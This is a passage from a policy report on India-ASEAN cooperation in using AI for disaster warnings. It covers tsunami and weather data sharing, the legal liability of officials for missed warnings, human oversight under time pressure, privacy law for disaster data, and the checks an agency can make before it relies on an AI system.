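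Countries share live readings much less completely. UNESCO-IOC's *2024 IOTWMS Capacity Assessment of Tsunami Preparedness in the Indian Ocean* (2024) reports survey answers from 22 countries, including India and five ASEAN members: Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand. Nine of the 22 shared all their seismic data in real time, and ten shared some. Eight shared all their sea-level data in real time, and four shared some. UNESCO-IOC warns that this low level of exchange could make tsunami warnings less accurate.

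The gap in sea-level data is more serious, because some tsunamis do not start with a large earthquake. In December 2018, part of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau collapsed into the sea, and the resulting waves killed 437 people. An AI system that used only seismic data could miss such a tsunami.

The system's long-term goal is to issue a confirmed warning within ten minutes of a tsunami's origin. In water 4,000 metres deep, a tsunami travels at about 710 kilometres an hour, so it covers nearly 120 kilometres in ten minutes. A sensor further away than that cannot confirm the wave in time, however fast the software is. India has seven seabed pressure recorders and 36 tide gauges, according to ICG/IOTWMS's *Working Group 2 on Tsunami Warning, Detection and Dissemination* (2025). The meeting's participants named sparse sensors, delayed data and the short distance between many faults and the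 coast as obstacles to the goal.

Even the three providers do not share all their data with each other. At the same meeting, an Indonesian official described India's data sharing as "partial". Indonesia runs several hundred seismic stations and reported sharing data from 21 of its broadband stations. It had also recently put live readings from 20 more tide gauges on a public website. The group agreed to form a small team to recommend ways to share more data, including among the three providers.

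Indonesia is also trying out AI to process earthquake signals. The 2025 meeting report describes the tools as deployed, but Padmanabham and Al-Ismaili wrote in March 2026 that Indonesia was still "experimenting". The country's warning system already aims to send warnings within three minutes of an earthquake, according to a presentation at a meeting of CRESCENT (2025), an American earthquake research centre. Seismologists locate an earthquake by comparing when its waves reach different stations. If all the stations are on one side of the earthquake, the estimated location can be far off, so readings from India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands could help Indonesia with earthquakes off northern Sumatra.

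This network covers only part of ASEAN. Vietnam, the Philippines and other countries on the South China Sea receive tsunami advice through the Pacific system, which includes a centre in Beijing. Officials could agree on fuller sharing for the Indian Ocean through the Indian Ocean system's existing governing group. According to ICG/IOTWMS's *Fifteenth Session of the Intergovernmental Coordination Group*, the group was due to begin a three-day meeting in Muscat on 17 November 2026, the day the leaders adopted the Manila statement.

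### Weather data

India and the ASEAN states already have a stronger commitment on weather observations than the one they made in Manila. All of them belong to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather. Under its 2021 data policy, members "shall" exchange a core set of data free of charge and "should" exchange a wider set.

The core set includes readings from the Global Basic Observing Network, which WMO members agreed to establish in 2019. According to a brochure by SOFF, a UN fund for weather observations, members have to collect and exchange the most essential observations at a minimum density and frequency. The standard is roughly one surface station every 200 kilometres, reporting hourly, and one balloon station every 500 kilometres, reporting twice a day. The WMO cannot punish a country that doesn't meet this standard.

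Small island states and the least developed countries had only 9 per cent of the surface stations and 13 per cent of the balloon stations that the standard requires, according to SOFF (2026). Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste were among the least developed countries, but the averages cover dozens of countries and may not fit any of these four.

SOFF also reports ECMWF experiments in which adding surface and balloon stations reduced forecast errors by more than 30 per cent in parts of Africa and by up to 20 per cent in the Pacific islands. There is no equivalent figure for Southeast Asia. Balloons were especially useful in the tropics because they measure wind and moisture at heights where ground stations cannot.

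AI forecasts would benefit too, because they rely on the same observations. A new balloon station in Laos could improve forecasts in Thailand and Vietnam, but Laos would have to pay for the balloons, which is a good argument for joint funding.

Data can also arrive in a form that software can't read. In yearly tests in 2024 and 2025, India, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar failed to deliver several types of aviation weather warning in the standard machine-readable format, according to the UN's aviation agency (ICAO, 2026). They may well have issued the same warnings as ordinary text, which a forecaster can read but an automated system may miss.

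Regional centres check and combine some of the data. One in Tokyo monitors the quality of observations from countries including Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam, according to JMA's *Quality Performance Report* (2026). RIMES, an intergovernmental warning centre in Thailand, helps countries around the Indian Ocean set up sea-level stations. ASEAN's weather services also agree on joint seasonal outlooks. They used presentations, questionnaires and discussion to produce the outlook for June to August 2025, according to ASEANCOF (2025). This process is fast enough for planning reservoirs and crops but too slow for issuing warnings.

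### Satellite images

Satellite images are the easiest data to get after a major disaster. Space agencies supply them free of charge under the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, as they did for Myanmar in 2025. India's space agency joined in 2001. National disaster authorities can register even if their countries have no satellites, and can then request help at any hour.

Cloud can delay usable images, as it did in Mandalay. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, but each one passes over a given place only every few days. The Charter covers sudden disasters, so it does not help with a drought or with mapping houses before a flood. Agencies usually license the images for the emergency only, so a team that later wants to train an AI model on them may need separate permission.

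Besides emergency images, India can offer government satellite images that show detail no finer than 5 metres, which its 2023 space policy makes free. These are detailed enough to map a flood, but finding damaged buildings in Mandalay required half-metre detail. For relief work, a promise of quick access to India's sharpest images would be more useful, but governments guard such images most closely.

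NISAR, a radar satellite that India and the United States launched in July 2025, could help with risk maps. It scans nearly all land every 12 days, and its data are free. Slow ground movement between two passes can reveal an unstable slope. Countries would still need people to turn the data into maps, and progress on the ASEAN-India space programme's ground stations has been slow.

### Why governments hold data back

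Security is the most obvious reason for countries not to share data. A sharp image of a port shows both the damage and the warships, and a seabed sensor that detects tsunamis may also pick up submarines. Some of the best underwater microphones belong to the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. Usama Kadri of Cardiff University told the tsunami working group that his detection system had access to only four of the organisation's six hydroacoustic stations.

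Weather services can also sell some observations to airlines and insurers, so a finance ministry may be reluctant to share them and lose the income. Officials may also fear blame, because hourly dam records can show that an operator opened the gates too late. Agencies can admit errors to partners, as the tsunami providers have done. Australia's centre told the working group that software and human errors had led it to issue ten incorrect bulletins across 2024 and 2025.

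Sometimes a government has no data to send, or nobody to send it. Outsiders can find this hard to tell from secrecy, as a dispute over the Brahmaputra shows. The river rises in Tibet and flows through north-eastern India into Bangladesh. China had agreed in a memorandum to send India readings from three stations twice a day during the flood season, starting on 15 May. In August 2017, India's foreign ministry said it had received none that season.

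The two armies had been facing each other since June at Doklam, a disputed area near the border between Bhutan and China. Many Indian commentators thought China was using the data as leverage. China's foreign ministry said China could not collect the readings because it was upgrading the stations. But the BBC reported that Bangladesh was still receiving data from China, which made this explanation harder to accept. China resumed sending data to India in 2018, but the memorandum expired in 2023.

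The missing readings probably did limited damage, since most of the Brahmaputra's water in India comes from rain and tributaries further downstream. But the case shows that even an agreement with fixed stations, dates and times can fail during a political crisis. The promise in Manila includes none of these details. An automatic system that depended on a neighbour's gauge would need a backup forecast in case the readings stopped.

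India also withholds river data. Its government classifies detailed readings from the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra basins because India shares these rivers with its neighbours. This is a smaller problem between India and ASEAN, which share only a few rivers along the border with Myanmar. ASEAN could use Indian gauge records mainly as training data. A model like Google's can apply what it learns from one river to another, so old records from a monsoon river in India could improve a forecast in Laos.

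Old records are usually less sensitive than live ones. A seismic recording from 2015 no longer gives anyone an advantage in a crisis, so governments could start by releasing archives after a delay of, say, five years. River records are a partial exception, because countries argue over past flows when they negotiate how to divide the water.

Federated learning could avoid some of these disputes. Each country trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a shared centre. The centre averages the changes and returns an improved model. India would not have to hand over its gauge records, although a determined expert can sometimes work out details of the data from these changes. The method requires trained staff and computers in every country, and it does not supply live readings from upstream.

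### Unequal instruments and staff

The countries differ widely in capacity. India's tsunami centre has 17 seismometers and 32 satellite-positioning stations in addition to its sea-level instruments. Its computing facility has 15.5 petaflops (15.5 million billion calculations a second) reserved for AI, according to the 2025 working group report. India's weather service also has more than 40 radars, which track rain as it falls.

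Timor-Leste has far less. To meet the global observing standard, it needs to improve one surface station and install one balloon station, according to a project document by SOFF (2026). The standard requires few stations because it serves global forecasting and allows long distances between them. But Timor-Leste is mountainous, so another project is installing nine more automatic stations to measure how the weather differs between valleys.

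That second project costs about 21.7 million dollars over five years, according to SOFF (2026). It covers weather stations and the warning services that use them. Partners pledged not much more than that amount in 2026 for ASEAN's whole disaster programme.

Donors also pay for much of the work elsewhere. The final report on Cambodia and Laos by CREWS (2025) lists related projects, including a Canadian-backed programme worth 10 million Canadian dollars for warnings in small island states and Southeast Asia, and a 7.9 million euro programme for seasonal forecasts and farm insurance. Japan paid for Myanmar's three weather radars in the 2010s, but a radar needs spare parts, electricity and technicians long after the donor's project ends.

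Specialists are scarce as well. Of the 22 countries in the UNESCO-IOC survey, only 12 could analyse live seismic and sea-level data for a tsunami threat, and 10 could run tsunami models. Nine relied entirely on the three providers for their threat assessments. UNESCO-IOC does not consider national modelling essential, because the providers already supply detailed forecasts.

The same division of labour would suit AI. Timor-Leste could use a good forecast from Jakarta, Delhi or Singapore instead of training its own weather model, but it would still need instruments and staff to check that forecast against the weather in its own valleys. Indonesia has already trained Timorese tsunami staff on the job.

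### A foreign model or a regional one?

The case for using global models is strong. Companies such as Google have spent far more on them than any weather service in the region could, and some of the models are free to download. Once a service has its own copy, the company cannot switch it off. But every forecast still requires a new analysis of the world's weather, usually from ECMWF or an American agency. With downloaded models, relying on foreign governments and public agencies may therefore be a bigger problem than relying on the company.

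In June 2025, the US Department of Defense gave only a few days' notice that it would stop distributing microwave data from its weather satellites. Forecasters around the world use the data to see the structure of cyclones beneath their clouds. After protests, the department postponed the cut-off and then cancelled it. India and ASEAN had no say in the decision.

Services that run on a company's own computers are riskier. Google could change or end its river forecasts or its phone-based earthquake alerts, and a disaster agency would have no copy to use instead. An agency that relies on them should have a written agreement that sets a notice period for such changes and gives it access to past forecasts so that it can check their accuracy.

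A regional model could show local weather in more detail and give governments more control, and they no longer have to build one from scratch. In 2024, researchers at Norway's weather service described an AI model they had trained on 43 years of global data and then refined with about three years of detailed Nordic data. India and ASEAN could refine an open model in the same way, but they would first need a detailed record of their own weather.

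India's regional reanalysis provides part of such a record. It covers mainland Southeast Asia and western Indonesia but stops at 120 degrees east, which leaves out most of the Philippines and all of Timor-Leste. Extending it would require old station and radar records from ASEAN's weather services. The reported Manila promise does not mention these records.

The computing would be fairly cheap. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 specialised chips for about four weeks, which is roughly 21,500 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $65,000. If adapting an open model takes a tenth as much computing, ten attempts in a year would also cost about $65,000. Six specialists at $40,000 each would add $240,000 a year. A very detailed model would cost more, and storing the data and running forecasts day and night would add to the total.

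On these assumptions, the 5 million dollars that India added to the joint science fund in 2022 would pay for about 16 years of such work, but less than a quarter of Timor-Leste's project. India and ASEAN can therefore afford to adapt a global model together, and have little reason to build one from scratch. Most of any new money should go to weather stations, gauges and the people who maintain them, because every model needs readings from these instruments, no matter who owns the model.

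## Who answers for a mistake, and what protects the people affected?

Even an agency with live readings from every gauge and a well-tested model will make mistakes. The AI clause, as quoted by IANS, leaves it to national law to settle who answers for them. Indian law protects officials who act honestly, which makes compensation hard to get. Most of India's data protection law does not take effect until May 2027. For now, people's best protection is the checking an agency does before it relies on a system.

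### A flood that nobody forecast

Suppose a company develops a flood model and a supplier installs it for an Indian state's forecasting service. One evening the model gives a river town a 1 per cent chance of flooding. The district authority evacuates nobody, and the river floods the town at 3 a.m.

The flood alone does not prove that anyone was at fault, because an event with a 1 per cent chance should happen one time in a hundred. Investigators would have to find out what went wrong, if anything did. The table gives one possible mistake for each party. The last column covers a second case, in which a damage map omits a settlement and aid arrives three days late.

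| Party | Missed flood | Omitted settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model on too few large floods | Trained the model only on images of cities |
| Supplier | Never tested it on the local river | Used building outlines from five years earlier |
| Forecasting or mapping service | Overlooked a broken gauge | Did not mark the areas hidden by cloud |
| Disaster agency | Had no other source of warnings | Sent aid only to places on the map |
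| Official | Ignored a call that the river was rising | Ignored a call from the settlement |

Section 73 of India's main disaster law, the Disaster Management Act of 2005, bars any suit or prosecution over work done in good faith under the Act. It covers governments, disaster authorities, their officers and anyone working on their behalf. Under India's General Clauses Act of 1897, an act is in good faith if it is honest, even if it is negligent. An officer who carelessly misread a forecast is therefore probably safe from a claim for damages.

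The supplier could argue that it was working on the authority's behalf and so has the same protection. A developer that only put its model online for anyone to download could not make that argument, but the families would still have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and that a flaw in the model caused the deaths. The licences of free models also usually disclaim liability.

Section 74 gives officers immunity for the warnings they issue and for action taken on them. It doesn't mention warnings they fail to issue, so an official is legally safer after a false alarm than after a missed flood. The immunity covers only officials, and anyone who circulates a false warning that leads to panic can face up to a year in prison. A company with a flood model therefore has a good reason to send its alerts through the public authority.

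An officer who refuses or abandons his duties can also go to prison for up to a year, but only if the government permits the prosecution. Relying on a forecast that turns out wrong is not a refusal of duty.

Only India's High Courts and Supreme Court can hear cases about what authorities do under the Act, so the families could not go to a local civil court. They could ask a High Court to find that the state had violated their relatives' constitutional right to life. Indian courts have awarded compensation on that basis, chiefly for deaths in custody. Courts can also order an authority to do its duty, as in 2021, when the Supreme Court told the NDMA to draw up guidelines for payments to the families of people who died of Covid-19. The Act lists adequate warning systems for vulnerable communities among the measures that states are to take, so survivors might have more success getting a better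 system than getting money for the failure of the old one.

Philippine law is stricter, at least as written. The country's 2010 disaster law makes dereliction of duty that leads to deaths a crime, punishable by six to twelve years in prison, a fine, or both. Under the Local Government Code, local governments and their officials are not exempt from liability for death or injury. National agencies are better protected, because the constitution forbids suits against the state without its consent. A mayor who followed a reasonable forecast would probably not be guilty of dereliction, but one who ignored calls from people on the riverbank might be.

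Under a 1996 Thai law, people harmed by an official's wrongful act in the course of duty can sue the agency but not the official. The agency can recover the compensation from the official only if the act was intentional or grossly negligent.

### A settlement missing from the map

The second case is harder to bring to court, because the residents may never learn that a map determined where the lorries went. The World Bank's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021) describes a hypothetical country that trains a damage model on images of its capital after an earthquake. The model undercounts damage in rural areas and informal settlements, so the capital receives too much of the reconstruction money. This unintended result could occur even if everyone acted in good faith.

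The same Indian immunities apply here. The Disaster Management Act also forbids discrimination in relief based on sex, caste, community, descent or religion. If most residents of the settlement missing from the data belonged to one caste, they could cite that rule, though they might have to show that the gap was not accidental. The rule does not list poverty or remoteness, which are more common reasons for a gap. A 2025 amendment made central ministries responsible for assessing damage, so the residents would at least know where to send their complaint.

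In Thailand, the residents could ask an administrative court to rule that an agency had neglected its duty or delayed unreasonably. In the Philippines, the case would again depend on what the local officials knew. If the settlement's leader had reported the damage on the first day but the mayor waited for a satellite map to confirm it, the mayor would have a weak defence.

People harmed by a mistake in a map may also be unable to sue its maker. UN bodies such as UNOSAT have immunity from lawsuits, and a foreign company that provided its map for free has no contract with anyone in the settlement. India could also be the foreign mapmaker. Its Disaster Management Act allows the government to support other countries after a major disaster, so honest mapping work for Laos might be protected in Indian courts. The AHA Centre and the NDMA could agree in writing beforehand on who checks a shared map,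 who corrects it, and how quickly.

### How much immunity is reasonable?

Eburn (2008) examined under Australian law a proposal by Kumar and Srivastava, two writers on tsunami law, that governments should be strictly liable, even without fault, for failing to warn. He found that suing over a missing warning might be easier than suing rescuers but would still face considerable legal hurdles. He also feared that such lawsuits could weaken communities' resilience in the long run.

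Fear of prosecution can also silence experts. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later, but by then the case was widely known among forecasters.

An agency with full immunity has less reason to look for errors, because it never pays for them. The Thai arrangement seems the best of the three for AI systems. Families have somebody to sue, the night-shift officer does not risk her house, and the agency has a financial reason to test its software and to demand a warranty from the supplier.

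### Keeping a person in charge when minutes count

How much a person can decide depends on the time left after allowing for the alert and the evacuation. Suppose a sensor detects a flash flood 40 minutes before it reaches a village. Residents need 25 minutes to walk to high ground, and an alert needs 3 minutes to reach most of them, which leaves 12 minutes for the decision. If the duty officer has to phone two superiors and each takes 6 minutes to answer, the calls use up all 12 minutes.

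Before the rains begin, the agency should therefore settle who may decide to issue a warning. The Disaster Management Act lets a district authority delegate its powers to any officer by written order, so an Indian district could authorise the night duty officer to sound the siren alone. It could also let the system send the alert automatically after five minutes unless she cancels it. This default would take effect if she were asleep or on another call, and for a flash flood it should usually be to warn.

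People can control an earthquake alert only beforehand, when they choose the threshold and test the system, and afterwards, when they review false alarms and can switch the system off. "Human oversight" in a procurement document can mean any of these, or an officer with hours to study a river forecast, so the document should state the job title of the person who decides and how many minutes they have.

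### Too much trust, or too little

A person who can overrule a system may not do so. In a 1999 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

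Emergencies do not necessarily make people more sceptical of machines. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people to a meeting room, then smoke and an alarm simulated a fire. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half had seen it lose its way minutes earlier.

People can also rely too little on an algorithm. In forecasting experiments reported in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The ambulance dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial may have discounted their AI alerts for the same reason.

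These results come from students, volunteers and ambulance calls, and experienced flood officers may behave differently. The results are still a reason to distrust a design whose only safeguard is that an officer can say no. A 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn suggests one improvement. Participants used temperature forecasts and a decision aid to choose whether to salt a town's roads. Giving them the probability of frost improved their decisions, but a small reduction in false alarms did not. The officer could also record her own judgement before she sees the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that steps of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI, although users liked them less. An agency with only 12 minutes to decide would have to keep such steps very short and practise them in drills.

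### Personal data in a disaster

Rescuers may want to know where phones were when a building fell, who posted a call for help, what a drone can see in a courtyard, and which families are already on an aid register. The World Bank warns that people working on disaster projects are often tempted to relax privacy protections for speed or detail.

Section 7(h) of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) lets an organisation use personal data without consent to keep people safe or help them "during any disaster". It uses the definition of a disaster in the Disaster Management Act, which requires substantial loss or suffering beyond the community's capacity to cope. That Act elsewhere distinguishes a disaster from a "threatening disaster situation", so a phone company that shares customers' locations the evening before a flood may fall outside the exception. A state agency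 could instead rely on a separate exception for its legal functions.

The four kinds of data raise different problems:

- **Phone locations** identify people even without names. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of 1.5 million phone users. Counts of phones per district are much safer and often sufficient for planning shelters.
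- **Social media posts** are outside the Indian law if the person concerned made the data public. If a woman posts her own address and asks for rescue, the law does not restrict what others do with it. If her neighbour posts it for her, the law still applies.
- **Drone and satellite images** can endanger a whole village. In another invented example from the World Bank, engineers remove the location data from an image of a flood-prone community in a conflict area, but fighters recognise the landscape. This could easily happen in Myanmar.
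- **Aid registers** contain names, losses and sometimes fingerprints. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disclosed that hackers had reached data on more than 515,000 people, including people separated from their families by conflict, migration and disasters.

An organisation that uses the disaster exception must still secure the data, report breaches, and keep the data accurate and complete if it will use them to make a decision about someone. But people have a right to see and correct only the data they gave voluntarily or with consent. A family left off a relief list compiled under the exception could file a grievance, but could not use the right of access to demand its record.

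The Act also doesn't require state bodies to erase data they no longer need, and the central government can exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. If an Indian company processes Filipinos' phone records under a contract with an agency in Manila, most of the Act does not apply to that work, though the company must still secure the data and remains responsible overall for compliance. Cooperation with ASEAN would therefore depend on the other country's law and on the contract.

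None of these rules was in force when the leaders met in Manila. The wider duties and penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. The Data Protection Board, which is to hear complaints, had no chairperson or members in mid-November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). In January, the ministry proposed bringing the exemptions for state bodies into force immediately, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy research centre. The exemptions would then have applied before the duties did. Until May, people's main protection against misuse by the state is the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right and that any intrusion on it must be lawful and proportionate.

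The Philippines already has a working data privacy law and regulator. Its Data Privacy Act of 2012 allows agencies to process ordinary personal data without consent to respond to a national emergency, but people have the right to see and correct their data whether or not they consented. Singapore's data protection law allows companies to use data without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life, health or safety. The law does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate government rules.

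### When relief data becomes surveillance

Singapore also has the region's clearest case of data collected for one purpose later being made available for another. The government introduced its TraceTogether app in 2020 to trace contacts of people with Covid-19 and assured users that it would use the data only for that. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

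The consequences can be worse for refugees. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi government then passed the details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The agency said it had asked for permission, but most of the refugees interviewed said nobody had told them their data would be shared. A family that needs a ration card is hardly free to refuse to give its data. The ICRC's data protection handbook, revised in 2024, therefore treats consent as an unreliable basis for handling personal data in humanitarian work and asks organisations to assess the risks to people before they adopt a new technology.

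Limits on collection and storage protect people better than a signature. The World Bank recommends collecting only what a project needs, removing or blurring sensitive details before publication, and destroying sensitive data when the project ends. In joint guidance revised in 2023, the UN and its partner agencies also call for a defined purpose and a deletion schedule. Indian rules may conflict with this advice. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a rule that requires organisations to keep personal data and processing records for at least a year to help with police queries, so a charity might not be allowed to delete its relief list after three months.

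Protecting privacy can also make disaster planning less accurate. In another World Bank example, privacy rules prevent a city from splitting phone data by age or sex, so its evacuation plan assumes that everyone is an able-bodied adult. Differential privacy, which protects people by adding small random errors to the data, can cause a similar problem. An error of 5 phones hardly matters in a city with 40,000, but in a hamlet with 12 it could hide nearly half the population or add people who are not there. For small places, a list kept by a trusted local health worker may be more accurate and easier to protect than anonymised phone data.

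### Checks before an agency relies on a system

The closest thing to international guidance on AI for disasters comes from a group that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 2020. Its report on warnings, forecasts and maps, ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), is informative but not binding. The World Bank's guidance is older and draws on meetings held in early 2020, before chatbots were in common use. Together with the humanitarian rules, these documents support six checks that even a small agency could make.

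Testing should start with past local events. ITU warns that an earthquake system will not work reliably if a signal falls outside the range of its training data. FloodSENS, a flood-mapping model that ITU cites, was right more than 90 per cent of the time on average, but its performance varied unexpectedly between tests. The number of past events also matters. A model that catches all 10 of a river's recorded floods could still miss about a quarter of floods in general, because a model with that miss rate would catch all 10 by luck about one time in twenty. If it catches 30 out of 30, the corresponding miss rate falls to about 10 per cent. Agencies with short records should therefore pool them with those of similar rivers.

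Another protection is to report a model's results separately for different places and groups. For example, a model that finds 85 of 100 flooded villages might find 72 of the 80 with a river gauge nearby (90 per cent) but only 13 of the 20 without one (65 per cent). The World Bank recommends making fairness tests of this kind a routine part of every project and involving residents in checking the data. Residents may know, for instance, that a village marked dry on the map was under water in 2019.

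The third check is to run the new system beside the old method for at least one season. Staff compare the two after each event to learn where the new one fails. A single season may not include a serious flood, so the test on past events is still needed.

A fallback has to work without the AI system or its internet connection, and preferably without its electricity supply. ITU repeats the WMO's advice to use several means of communication in parallel and maintain backups. The agency should switch the AI off during a drill, without telling staff in advance, and check whether the warning still goes out.

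Fifth, the agency needs a log of the data the system received, the model version, its output, the officer's decision and the time of each. Without this record, investigators in the missed-flood case could not tell whether the cause was a broken gauge, a bad model or a careless officer. The log also protects an officer who had good reasons for a decision that turned out badly.

People need a way to complain that is fast enough to help them. The Core Humanitarian Standard, which many aid organisations follow, includes a commitment that people can safely raise complaints and have them addressed. If a damage map misses a settlement, for example, people could report it by phone or at a desk in the relief camp, and a rule could require staff to add it to the delivery list and keep it there until someone has checked the report. People also need to know what to complain about. Muralee Thummarukudy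 of the UN Environment Programme said at a webinar reported by ITU that people subject to an AI system's output should know why decisions were taken.

More detailed standards may follow. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the same three UN bodies are continuing their work in a Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions, which plans a framework for assessing whether a country is ready to use AI in disaster work. The WMO, a founding member, supports international standards and governance frameworks for the field, according to its *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems*.

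### Do the checks cost lives?

An official who insists on perfect evidence before using a new flood model should have to explain the warnings missed in the meantime. Suppose the old method catches 6 of every 10 dangerous floods and the new model would catch 8. If an agency tests the model for two years before anyone may look at its forecasts, and 10 such floods occur in that time, two will arrive without a warning that the model could have given.

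But most of that loss comes from withholding the new forecasts, which the checks do not require. During the trial season, the duty officer can see both forecasts. If only the new model predicts a flood, she can phone the villages, move the ambulances and put the buses on standby, which would do little harm if the model is wrong. The agency should wait for the full results before it drops the old method or lets the model cancel a warning, because those steps could leave people worse off than before.

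Testing a system on past floods need not take long, because a computer can replay them in days or weeks. Finding the old records is usually the slow part, and an agency can start on that before it has chosen a supplier.

A damage map made overnight, like the one for Mandalay, can't be tested for a season before it is used. Relief teams should use such a map as soon as it exists, but only to add places to the list of those needing help. They should not take a settlement off the list because the map marks no damage there, at least until someone has visited it or reached its residents by phone.
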